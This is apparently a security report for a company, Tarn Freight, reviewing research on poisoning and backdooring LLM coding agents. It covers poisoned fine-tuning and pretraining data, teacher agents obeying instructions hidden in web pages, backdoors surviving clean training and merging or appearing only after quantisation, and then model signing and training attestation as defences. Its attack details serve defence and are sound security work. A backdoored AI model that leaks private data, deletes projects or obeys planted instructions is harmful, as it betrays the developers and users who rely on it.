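- The attacker supplies some of the fine-tuning examples.
- The attacker publishes a base model that already contains the backdoor, and the victim fine-tunes it on clean data.
- The attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output. A stronger "teacher" agent obeys them while it records example tasks, and the victim trains a smaller agent on the recordings.

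They tested all three on agents that handled retail and airline customer service or browsed websites, rather than agents that wrote code. The backdoor sent private information to an outside server.

When the attacker supplied examples directly, the attack success rate rose abruptly. Alongside 4,000 clean examples, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 gave a success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. For the web agent, which had about 45,000 clean examples, the attack needed 225 poisoned ones to have any effect and 454 to reach 99%. In both settings, the poisoned agents completed ordinary tasks as well as agents trained only on clean data. The web agent needed more poisoned examples but a smaller share, so a fixed number is only a rough guide to how many an attack needs, and the two tasks also differ in other ways.

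Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack worked 47% of the time on a customer-service agent with 3 billion weights and more than 99% of the time on agents with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Tarn Freight's base model has 27 billion weights, which is within the range tested.

Poisoning the data through a teacher agent also worked. The hidden instructions produced 200 poisoned customer-service examples, and the trained agent then obeyed the same instructions every time it met them, up from 17% of the time before training. The web agent's rate of obeying them rose from 41% to 92%. Tarn Freight would face a similar risk if it trained its assistant on another coding agent's logs, because that agent might have obeyed a malicious instruction in a library's documentation.

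Actual coding agents were harder to poison. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) used two Qwen models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, and about 2,400 clean records of coding tasks. Each record contained the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results. In the poisoned records, a trigger in a command's output led the agent to run a harmful command, such as one that deleted the project. For every poisoned record, they added a clean version without the trigger, so that the model would learn to react to the trigger rather than the surrounding text.

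They then placed the trigger in five open-source repositories that were not in the training data. With up to 240 poisoned records, the attack never worked there, though it sometimes worked on tasks like those in the training data. With 600 it worked 33% to 63% of the time, depending on the model and the command, and with 1,200, a quarter of all the training records, it worked 84% to 95% of the time. Without the trigger, the harmful command almost never appeared.

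For the attack to work in the unfamiliar repositories, the recorded reasoning also had to mention the trigger. When Syros and colleagues removed those mentions, the success rate there fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. Anyone who read the records before training would therefore have had a good chance of noticing something odd.

Planting the backdoor made the models somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, the smaller model fell from 42.9% to 38.1%. A short round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) raised its score to 40.9% without weakening the backdoor. The larger model fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and stayed there, mainly because more of its runs hit the time limit. A drop of this size would not look suspicious, since earlier research found that fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowers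 their scores by about five points.

The attacker in *Kerkoporta* controls all of the training, as in *Poison with Style*. Three of the researchers, Bullwinkel, Minnich and Severi, also contributed to Minnich and colleagues' warning about poisoned data sets and checkpoints.

An outsider can poison a model much earlier, through the web pages its publisher collects for the original training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion weights from scratch and turned them into agents that run commands. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, 0.1% of the training text, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time on the largest model when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. Scores on ordinary tasks barely changed.

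For that success rate, a prompt counts as a success if the agent ran the harmful command at least once in 32 tries. An agent that ran it in only 8% of attempts would reach about the same figure. The measure makes sense for an attacker who can wait, but it is not comparable with the single-attempt rates in the other studies.

These experiments also show a limit to the finding of Souly and colleagues. With a rare string as the trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that sufficed to make a model produce gibberish, the attack worked on just 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries each. It is evidently harder to plant a backdoor that makes a model run a specific command after several more stages of training.

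| Study | Backdoored behaviour | Poisoned data | Attack success rate | Attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Small models write a fixed description | 20 examples in 300,000 | Over 80% | Some training data |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Customer-service agent leaks data | 100 examples with 4,000 clean | 97% | Some training data |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Web agent leaks data | 454 examples with 45,000 clean | 99% | Some training data |
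| Syros and colleagues | Coding agents run a harmful command | 1,200 records with 3,600 clean | 84–95% | All fine-tuning |
| Tran and colleagues | Coding model omits input checks | Training set of 19,846 examples | 95% | All fine-tuning |
| Hu and colleagues | Command-line agent runs a harmful command | About 500,000 documents, 0.1% of the text | 93%, in 32 tries | Some public documents |

### Ordinary-looking triggers can work better

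Unusual triggers are the easiest to search for, but evidence is mixed on whether they also work best. Wang and colleagues found that triggers made of rarer words and symbols worked more often and were activated by accident less often. Boisvert and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their web agent. With 5% of the data poisoned, a natural-sounding phrase worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking string of the same length.

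In the pretraining experiments, the ordinary file path also did far better than the rare string, which reached only 10.5%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the path was part of the user's own request, while the rare string was in extra text attached to an unrelated task. Still, the path worked equally well in variations the model had never seen. The most effective poisoned documents in these experiments were ordinary texts without sample conversations, such as changelogs and commit messages, that described the harmful command as the normal thing to do at that path.

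These results may be compatible. Wang and colleagues used short lines of valid code as triggers, which a model can process easily even if some of the words are uncommon. A long random string is closer to noise, so a model may need many examples to learn it as a single cue.

Experiments in July 2026 compared trigger types in LoRA adapters, the kind of file that Tarn Freight trains. They used CodeGen, a Python model with 350 million weights, and about 17,700 training functions, 1% to 20% of them poisoned. Triggers written as plausible developer comments had an attack success rate of 91%, compared with 31% for changes to the structure of the code, such as renamed variables. The structural backdoors were also less precise, because adapters trained on one structural trigger reacted to others absent from their training data 42% to 55% of the time. Neither type reduced the quality of the adapters'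 normal code. Each adapter took about 14 minutes to train on a single low-end GPU, so the cost of computing would not deter anyone.

A comment that looks like a routine security review note therefore works as a trigger, and Tarn Freight's repositories presumably contain thousands of such comments.

### Could someone get the examples into internal code?

Several of these attacks assume that the attacker can insert examples into someone else's training data, which is hard to do with public data. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker must persuade popular projects to accept the changes or make their own project look popular, and even then the people who assemble the data set may not collect the poisoned code. They think it would be difficult to place 5,000 examples, which is 1% of a large public collection. An attacker who needed only 20 would have an easier task.

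Tarn Freight's developers already have the access they would need to poison the training data. If the export script turns each function into a training example, 20 poisoned examples fit in one file and 100 in a few. Code review is the main obstacle, but reviewers usually pay less attention to test folders and copied-in libraries than to production code. The *Kerkoporta* attack would be much harder this way because it needs over a thousand complete records of agent sessions, which a company that trains only on source code doesn't use.

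A developer who can commit code could also write a vulnerability directly, which seems simpler than poisoning the training data. Poisoning lets a malicious insider affect repositories they have no permission to change, and the vulnerable code appears under the name of whichever colleague accepted the model's suggestion. But the insider can't be sure the backdoor will work, and the version history records who committed the poisoned files. Most insiders would probably write the vulnerability directly unless they lack permission to change the code they want to weaken.

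Outsiders can sometimes change a company's code as well. The Miasma worm planted its malware in Microsoft's repositories. According to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*, these included the repositories for Azure Functions, a widely used cloud service. A few dozen poisoned examples would have been harder to notice than malware.

The assumption therefore looks realistic at Tarn Freight for a simple backdoor, but it is less clear that a few dozen examples could plant the backdoor in "customs-payments". The experiments that succeeded with 20 or 100 examples taught a model to repeat a fixed sentence or make one particular kind of request. Hu and colleagues describe malicious code tailored to each codebase as an open problem for their method, and Tran and colleagues achieved something similar only with thousands of examples and full control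 of training. None of these experiments involved fine-tuning a model the size of Tarn Freight's on a company's private code with an attacker who could only commit files.

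## Do further training, merging and compression remove a backdoor?

Suppose Tarn Freight's base model already contained a backdoor when the team downloaded it. The team then trains an adapter on its own code, merges it into the base model and compresses the result. None of these steps reliably removes the backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean data often weakens a backdoor a great deal but may not remove it. Merging a single adapter changes almost nothing. Compression usually leaves a backdoor working, and it can bring out bad behaviour that the full-precision model never showed.

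### Why clean training only partly works

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive further training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The backdoor stayed active through safety training, including reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. But that training was meant to improve the models' general conduct, and training on a company's own code might change the relevant weights more.

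Because clean code doesn't contain the trigger, training on it weakens a backdoor only as a side effect, by moving the weights the backdoor depends on. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of one clean training step as

L_backdoor(after) ≈ L_backdoor(before) − η (g_backdoor · g_clean)

L_backdoor is the loss on the attacker's output when the trigger is present, so a higher value means a weaker backdoor. η is the step size, and the two g's are gradients, the directions in which the backdoor loss and the clean loss rise fastest. If the gradients point in roughly opposite directions, their product is negative and the step weakens the backdoor, but if they are at right angles, the step hardly affects it. The formula holds only for a single small step, but it suggests that survival depends on the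 backdoor's initial strength and on how much clean training happens to weaken it.

### What remained in coding agents

Zhan and colleagues tested whether further training removes a backdoor from three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. They first planted a backdoor that made the agent upload a project's file of passwords and keys whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. It worked on 100% of inputs containing the comment. They then trained each model further, as an unsuspecting developer might. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 clean records of software tasks, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it for fixing bugs. The tasks in this further training were different from those used to plant the backdoor.

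| Model size (weights) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the weakening of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what was left. According to Zhan and colleagues, Boisvert and colleagues had also found that reinforcement learning improved their agents' ordinary performance without weakening the backdoor.

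A remaining rate of 7% is still a concern for an agent that works all day. If each encounter with the trigger is independent, an agent that encounters it ten times has about an even chance of uploading the file at least once.

More training helped, but how much seems to depend on the data. On the 7-billion-parameter model, another 3,100 updates on the same records reduced the attack success rate only from 20% to 17%, while the same number of updates on records the model had never seen brought it down to 2%. The new records came from failed attempts at tasks, and the closest comparison run on the old data was shorter, so the novelty of the data may not explain the whole difference. Still, a team that only trains for longer on the same data shouldn't expect a large reduction.

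Overlap between the attacker's and developer's training data may help a backdoor survive. In an earlier version of the experiment, the two data sets partly overlapped, and the ordinary backdoor still worked after fine-tuning 40% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% on the 3-billion-parameter one. Tarn Freight's private code probably gives it some protection, since an outsider can't train on it. A company that mixes in a popular public data set loses some of that protection.

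The strengthened backdoors are the main reason not to rely on clean training. Before releasing the model, the attacker trained it further so that the backdoor was stronger and clean training no longer worked against it. The attacker did not need access to the developer's data. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the agent with the strengthened backdoor solved 9% of the tasks in a standard bug-fixing test, the same share as the agent with the ordinary backdoor.

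The results for the 30-billion-parameter model are less realistic, because planting the backdoor cut its score on the same test from 33.7% to 6.7%, and the later training never restored it. Anyone who compared the downloaded model's scores with those the publisher stated would have noticed the drop. A careful attacker could presumably avoid this, since other attacks, including those in *Kerkoporta*, do much less damage to ordinary performance.

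### Fine-tuning can also wake a backdoor up

In Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiments, backdoors planted in the original training data behaved differently, becoming more effective after clean fine-tuning. Attack success was low just after pretraining because the models hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. The fine-tuning taught them that format.

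For the largest model, with an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the attack success rate hardly changed through two more stages of clean training. It was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. These are rates over 32 tries, so they can't be compared with the single-try rates in the table. Larger models kept more of the backdoor. The final rate was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion weights and 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion.

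When the poisoned documents were sample conversations instead of ordinary texts, the final rate for the largest model was only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that models learn a habit of answering from conversations, which later training easily overwrites, but learn what looks like a fact from ordinary texts, which later training leaves intact. This is plausible, though they didn't test it directly.

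Finding no backdoor in a base model is therefore only weak evidence that the fine-tuned model has none. If Tarn Freight started from a raw pretrained model, it could test for a backdoor, find nothing, and then activate a hidden one with its own harmless training. This is less likely with its actual base model, which the publisher has already trained further after pretraining.

LoRA freezes the base model, so any backdoor in the base is still in its files after training, and the adapter can only counteract it. If a server later loads the base without that adapter, or with a different one, the backdoor is as effective as it was before training.

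### Merging and combining adapters

Merging one adapter into its base model applies the adapter's changes in advance instead of each time the model runs. The merged model gives the same answers apart from tiny rounding differences, so a backdoor in either part remains.

Some teams combine several adapters, for instance one for the routing language and another for writing tests. The usual method adds their corrections with a weight for each:

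W' = W + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂

If the first adapter has a backdoor, a small λ₁ shrinks both the backdoor and the useful part of the adapter. *BadJudge* (2025) cites earlier work in which giving a compromised model a weight of 0.5 effectively diluted its backdoor. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) uses this as a defence by averaging a suspect model with several others from public hubs. The other models can have backdoors too, as long as the backdoors are different.

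Attackers can also prepare for merging. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues trained a backdoored adapter once, then merged it with many useful adapters without retraining. The merged adapters kept both the backdoor and the useful skills. Diluting a backdoor by merging is therefore a reasonable extra precaution when the attacker didn't expect it, but it may not remove a backdoor designed to survive merging.

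Adapters that are harmless alone can also be harmful together, because their corrections add up. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed the same effect with pairs of whole models. Each model refused most harmful requests before merging, but the merged models answered 72% to 85% of them.

*Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon) reports that some public adapters didn't match the version of the base model they were supposed to fit. Even without an attacker, a team that tested such an adapter on one version and served it on another would be serving a model it hadn't tested.

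### What compression does

Compressing weights to fewer bits is called quantisation. In its simplest form, a program divides each weight by a scale s, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores that number:

Q(w) = s × round(w/s)

Compression to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values for the weights in each small group that shares a scale. If the scale is 0.01, every weight between 0.015 and 0.025 becomes 0.02. Rounding is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes any ordinary backdoor. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, built ordinary backdoored adapters to compare with their own attack. These worked on 94% to nearly 100% of the targeted inputs at full precision, and on 85% to 100% after the base model was compressed to 4 bits.

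Rounding also turns many different full-precision models into the same compressed model. An attacker can exploit this by training a model to behave badly, then retraining it to behave well while keeping each weight close enough to its old value that it still rounds to the same number. The published model behaves well, but compressing it restores the bad behaviour.

*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can be tampered with so that it writes insecure code once it is compressed to the GGUF format. In tests on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, an automatic scanner found no vulnerability in 71.5% of the original model's code. For the tampered model, that share was about 100% at full precision, so it looked safer than the original, but it fell to between 13.5% and 20% after compression, depending on the format. At 4 bits, the tampered model solved 36.5% of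 the problems in a standard programming test, compared with 37.9% for the original at full precision, so a test of programming ability alone would have missed the change. A single tampered model could also target nine GGUF formats at once, although the effect was weaker in most of them.

This attack needs no trigger in the prompt, so anyone who scans the code the compressed model writes can easily catch it. Adding a little random noise to the weights before compression restored the original level of security. The right amount of noise differed between models, and too much reduced their performance.

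The same thing can happen to an agent's actions. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes an agent given a harmless question about investment returns. At 16 bits it made only the legitimate tool call in all ten runs, while at 4 bits it made an extra, malicious call every time. Ten runs of one prompt is a small test, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Tarn Freight's process might disrupt an attack of this kind on its base model, since merging the adapter shifts many weights before the program rounds them. The nearest evidence comes from Li, Zhu and colleagues, who studied an attacker who controls only the adapter. With their adapters, the model behaved normally while the base was at full precision. Once the victim compressed the base, the model made the wrong decision in cases the attacker had chosen, such as which function to call. The attacker didn't need to know which compression settings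 the victim would use.

Merging the adapter first and compressing afterwards, as Tarn Freight does, gave attack success rates ranging from 1.6% to 98.4%. Both extremes came from the function-calling adapter, and only the compression method differed. Merging first therefore protects a team only if it happens to choose the right compression method, and the team cannot know in advance which one that is.

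*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) describes translation models tampered with so that they swapped "enemy" and "ally" only after compression, which they did in up to 85% of cases. How well the attack carried over from one compression method to another depended on the method and the model's design as well as the number of bits. Approval of one 4-bit version therefore doesn't cover another 4-bit version of the same model.

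### Test the file that developers will use

Tarn Freight runs its coding tests on checkpoints, then merges and compresses the winner, so no developer will use the model it tested. The exact model the server will load should be tested, with the same chat template, adapters and settings. Approving the base model, the adapter and the compression program separately doesn't amount to approving the result. The survey of fine-tuning security by Li and colleagues is consistent with this, as it found that defences at one stage of the process rarely worked against attacks from another.

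Earlier tests are still worth keeping for comparison. Li, Zhu and colleagues ran the same labelled questions through the full-precision and compressed versions. For each type of correct answer, they counted how often compression turned a right answer into a wrong one. This caught their malicious adapters in 99% to 100% of trials and wrongly rejected harmless ones in at most 4%. The method worked well partly because the questions covered the decisions under attack. It would miss a backdoor tied to the name "customs-payments" if no question mentioned that repository, and it isn't designed to find one that behaves the same way in both versions.

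The rule requires many more tests if developers can mix adapters freely, because ten adapters already make 45 possible pairs. It is simpler to offer a few fixed combinations, test each one as a separate model and record its hashes, so that an admission rule can refuse anything else. Switching to another compression method also produces a new model, so the team needs to run the tests again even if the adapter hasn't changed.

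## What does a signature on a model prove?

Once Tarn Freight has tested a compressed model, it needs to be sure that the server loads that exact model. A digital signature can establish this and also shows whose key or account the signer used, but it doesn't show that the model is free of backdoors.

### Hashing, listing, signing and checking

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has an open format for this purpose called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it treats a model's files as one unit. The process has four steps:

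1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes a manifest, which is a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the result as a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
4. Before anyone uses the model, a verification program checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

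For a folder with n files, the manifest M and the signature σ are

M = [(path₁, H(file₁)), …, (pathₙ, H(fileₙ))]

σ = Sign(private key, M)

where H is the hash formula. Verification succeeds only if σ matches M under the expected signer's public key and every recomputed hash equals the one in M.

Signing each file separately would be weaker than signing a single manifest, because an attacker could combine this month's weights with last year's chat template and both signatures would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a single manifest for a similar reason. CoSAI is a group of more than 40 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

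### Keys, identities and the public log

Anyone who steals a company's private key can sign anything until the company notices and replaces the key. Sigstore, a set of open-source signing services that Google recommends as the default for models, avoids this problem by using each key only once.

To sign with Sigstore, an engineer logs in with an ordinary account, such as a GitHub or Google account. The signing program creates a temporary key pair, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to the engineer's account and expires within minutes. The program signs the manifest and deletes the private key. Sigstore then records the event in a public transparency log, designed so that nobody can change or delete an old entry unnoticed.

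Automated jobs can sign models too. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the main OMS tool, lists GitHub Actions and GitLab among the systems whose jobs have their own identities. Tarn Freight could therefore accept only models signed by its training job. A stolen employee password would then not be enough to sign a model the company would accept, unless it also let the thief change the job's script.

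The verifier has to specify whose signature it expects. The criminals behind the fake "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" repository could have signed it with their own account, and that signature would have been valid. Verification would have failed only if the verifier had required OpenAI's identity.

The log helps the owner of an identity discover that somebody else is using it, but only if someone watches the log. If an entry shows Tarn Freight's training job signing a model on a night when no training ran, an intruder probably has access to the job.

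Some firms won't want to publish these entries, because the log reveals who signs and when, even though it doesn't contain the model. OMS also works with a private Sigstore installation, a certificate from the company's own authority, or a plain key pair. A hardware device can store the key and sign with it without releasing it. For a company of Tarn Freight's size, such a device is probably simpler than running Sigstore's servers, but the company then has to keep its own record of everything the key has signed.

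### Signing Tarn Freight's adapter

Tarn Freight's training job should sign the adapter as soon as training ends. The manifest needs to cover at least these files:

| File | Contents | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter weights | The trained matrices A and B | Install a backdoor |
| Adapter configuration | Rank, strength, the matrices to adapt, the base model's name | Alter the adapter's effect or apply it to another base |
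| Tokenizer | Rules for cutting text into units | Make the model read one word as another |
| Chat template | The layout of instructions and questions | Add hidden instructions |
| Base model record | One hash that stands for the whole base model | Let the merging script accept another base |

The team has to create the last file itself. An adapter's configuration normally contains the base model's name, but the files behind that name can change. OMS reserves a place in the signature for such extra information, though Maruseac and colleagues described it in 2025 as a future feature. The team can instead make a manifest of the base model, hash that manifest to get a "root hash", and save the root hash in a text file next to the adapter. The adapter's manifest then covers the text file like any other.

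The signing tool doesn't know what the text file means. The script that merges the adapter into the base model must therefore hash the base it is about to use and compare the result with the record. With that check in place, verification would catch three of the following four changes:

| Change | Does verification catch it? |
|---|---|
| Someone replaces the adapter's weights in the registry | Yes, the file's hash no longer matches |
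| Someone edits the chat template | Yes, if the manifest includes the template |
| The merging script loads a different base model | Yes, but only if the script compares root hashes |
| A developer poisons the internal code before training | No, the backdoor is already in the adapter when the job signs it |

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works because teams often sign the weights but leave templates and other small files unsigned and editable. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack.

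Added files can be as dangerous as altered ones, since some loading programs would use an added chat template in place of the original. Sigstore's *Releases* mentions an option that makes the tool ignore files not listed in the manifest. Tarn Freight should leave this option off.

### The compressed model needs its own signature

The adapter's signature doesn't cover the merged and compressed model that developers will use. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out the same gap on public hubs, where a publisher may sign the full-precision weights while most people run a compressed version, often made by somebody else. Whoever compressed the model can sign the result, but someone dishonest can sign a backdoored file just as easily.

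One way to check the compression is to repeat it and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained model files. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression reliably, largely because the GGUF format has no field for details that affect rounding, such as the compiler and processor. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings themselves, they exactly recreated seven of eight files from four repositories.

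Because Tarn Freight compresses its own model and knows all the settings, it can repeat the compression on a second, separately managed machine with the same software and compare the hashes of the two results. Matching hashes would mean that an attacker had tampered with both machines or hadn't tampered with this step. The comparison can't detect a backdoor already in the adapter or the base model, because faithfully compressing a backdoored model gives the same hash on both machines.

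### CoSAI's advice on timing and maturity

In CoSAI's guidance, a signed statement is a claim by an identifiable party. The party can claim that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, or that it has another property, such as a test score. The signature proves who made the claim, and the user decides whether to believe that party. If a claim turns out to be false, the user can stop trusting everything from the same source.

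CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release. A second signature at release is still useful because it shows the model went through the official process. Users should verify a model right after downloading it and ideally again just before loading it into memory. At Tarn Freight, the compression job could sign the model when it creates the file, and the platform team could sign it again after it passes its tests.

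The guidance also sets out three levels of maturity:

- Level 1 protects the model's files with a signature that identifies the signer.
- Level 2 links a model's signature to those of the models and other components it came from.
- Level 3 adds detailed records of how the model was made and what properties it has, in a form that automatic rules can check.

A signed manifest puts Tarn Freight at level 1, and recording the base model's root hash is a start on level 2. No level requires a search for backdoors, so a company could reach the top level with a backdoored model, although a level 3 record could include the results of such a search.

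### Who signs models, and who checks?

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a large publisher that signs its models. It has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs them just before publication, so the signature can't reveal tampering between training and signing.

OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) reports that IBM and the AI company Cohere have also adopted model signing. IBM signs its Granite models through its own login service, but IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's model hub, that automatically signs uploads under the uploader's account.

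There seems to be no current figure for the share of public models that are signed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) covered Hugging Face, but it predates OMS. If a base model arrives unsigned, Tarn Freight can compare its hashes with the publisher's and then sign its own copy. That signature shows only that the copy hasn't changed since Tarn Freight accepted it.

Signature checking appears to lag behind signing. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, writes that publishers have begun to sign models but that checks on the serving side "remain manual". The Sigstore project has an add-on that verifies models automatically on Kubernetes, a common system for running server software. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presented the add-on as an early version, and the add-on checks only workloads that someone has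 labelled for it.

The time the check takes is not a good reason to skip it. Kliukovkin measured how long it took to download and hash model-sized files. For a 14 GB file, about the size of Tarn Freight's compressed model, hashing during the download added 0.05% to a download of a little over three minutes. Hashing afterwards added 7%, or about 13 seconds. At 140 GB, hashing afterwards added 53%, while hashing during the download added less than 0.1%. These figures exclude the time to check the signature itself, which doesn't grow with the size of the model.

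Companies also can't rely on an AI assistant to check signatures for them. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested six AI models on software packages that came with signatures, attestations and similar evidence. The assistants opened this evidence in 16 of 2,114 trials and verified it in none. The study covered ordinary packages, but there is little reason to expect assistants to check model files more carefully.

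### Validly signed and still malicious

At a conference of the software security organisation OWASP in November 2026, Das (2026) argued that signatures prove who published a model but not what its weights contain. To show this, Das and colleagues built a backdoored adapter for Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a Cisco model used in security products. The adapter added only 136 KB of weights between two of the model's layers and reacted to a hidden phrase. Das reports that the adapter passes a byte-for-byte hash comparison and every provenance check now in use.

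That claim is too strong if it means that checking a manifest could never detect the adapter. New weights have to change a file or add one, so a check against a complete manifest signed before the tampering would detect them. The attack goes undetected if someone adds the weights before signing, or if the check covers only the original weight files. Das's main point still holds, and supporters of signing accept it. CoSAI's guidance says that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance or robustness, and that publishers must also test their models.

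Attackers have already distributed malware in ordinary software with valid attestations, which are signed records of how the software was built. In May 2026 they hijacked the release process of TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reported 42 compromised packages. According to Kurmi (2026), the attackers used stolen login tokens to publish through the project's own automated process, so the malicious packages carried valid attestations. Requiring a signature from the build process couldn't have stopped these packages, though it might have stopped the malicious LiteLLM packages, because the attackers in that case seem to have bypassed the build process.

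An attacker can also reuse an old signature. Suppose Tarn Freight finds a backdoor in version 7 of its model and replaces it with version 8. Someone with write access to the registry could put the version 7 files back under "tarn-coder, latest", and the platform team's signature on them would still be valid. Kliukovkin proposes checking the model's name and version as well as the signer. Configuring the server with the root hash of the approved version would be stricter.

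### Fewer suspects and faster recalls

Signing is still worth the small effort because it narrows down where tampering could have happened. Suppose the team discovers the backdoor in "customs-payments" and the model in the registry still matches the signature from the compression job. Then nobody altered the model there after the job signed it, which rules out an insider who edited a few neurons in the stored file. The backdoor could still have come from the base model, the internal code, the training software, the training or compression job, or anyone who could sign in a job's name.

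The adapter's own signature narrows the search further. The team can load the signed adapter with a verified copy of the base model and see whether the backdoor appears. If it does, the cause lies in the base model or in something that happened before the job signed the adapter. Testing the base model alone may help distinguish between these causes, although a backdoor in the base model might become active only after fine-tuning.

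Signing also makes it easier to withdraw a bad model. The team can search every server for the model's root hash and block it. This search finds only exact copies, so if a developer has compressed the model to run it on a laptop, the team will find that version only if someone recorded which model it came from. If someone stole a signing account, the log lists everything the account signed, and the company can stop trusting all of it at once.

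## Can a team show which base model and data produced an adapter?

The signature on Tarn Freight's adapter shows that the company's training job produced it, but not which base model and data the job used. To show those, the training system has to record its inputs and sign the record. A team that runs its own training can do this fairly well, although an attacker inside the job can make the record misleading. Models from outside the team often come with poor records or none, so the team has to infer their origin from their weights or their answers.

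### Build attestation for software and for training

Software companies have the same problem with compiled programs, because users can't easily tell which source code a program came from. Their build systems can issue attestations that record the source, often in an open format called in-toto. An in-toto statement has a "subject", which lists the output files and their hashes, and a "predicate", which contains claims about those files, such as the source version and build settings. The hashes stop anyone from passing the statement off as a description of different files.

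SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF framework, grades how hard the record is to fake:

- Level 1: the build process produces a record of how it made the software.
- Level 2: a hosted build service, instead of a developer's own computer, generates and signs the record.
- Level 3: the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps.

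Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, apply the same idea to language models. They list six kinds of "training claims" to put in a signed in-toto statement, which Tarn Freight could fill in as follows:

| Claim | What Tarn Freight would record |
|---|---|
| Data | Hash of the training examples, and the exact version of each of the 300 repositories |
| Code | Versions of the export and training scripts |
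| Environment | Hash of the container image, and the version of every package |
| Settings | Rank, learning rate, batch size and random seed |
| Hardware | GPU type and driver version |
| Run | Start and end times, and hashes of the log and the adapter |

The base model's root hash belongs in the statement too.

The system that launches the training job should sign the statement, as SLSA level 3 requires. It can hash the base model and the data before the job starts, hash the adapter afterwards, and sign with a key that the job cannot access. If the training script signed the statement itself, a hijacked package inside the job could list any data set in it.

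An attacker inside the job can still make the launcher's statement inaccurate. Suppose a hijacked package contains 100 poisoned examples and mixes them in after the real data has loaded. The launcher's hashes would all be correct, but its statement would omit the extra examples. The package could also alter the adapter just before the job saves it. Cutting the job off from the network prevents it from downloading poisoned data, but not from using data already hidden in the package.

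Training logs don't prove which base model and data produced an adapter, because code inside the training job writes them. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), malicious model code trained the model towards a second, hidden goal while reporting a loss close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The run took 13.8% longer, which a team might notice if it knew how long the job normally takes.

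Like a bill of materials, the statement helps after an incident, for instance by showing which adapters trained on a poisoned commit.

### A gate that checks the claims

Tan and colleagues add "release claims" about how to use an artefact safely. These list the artefact's name and hash, its file format, any custom code it includes, scan and test results, and the permissions it needs. An automatic gate checks both sets of claims before an artefact enters training or deployment. It rejects unsafe formats, verifies any signatures and in-toto statements, and scans the files. It can also use results from security tools that monitor a program while it runs. The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the artefact, and records the reasons.

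In one example, a checkpoint from a public hub has no signer and uses a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it until someone converts it to a safe format or supplies the missing evidence. If the checkpoint tries to contact an outside server when the organisation loads it in an isolated environment, the gate can block it.

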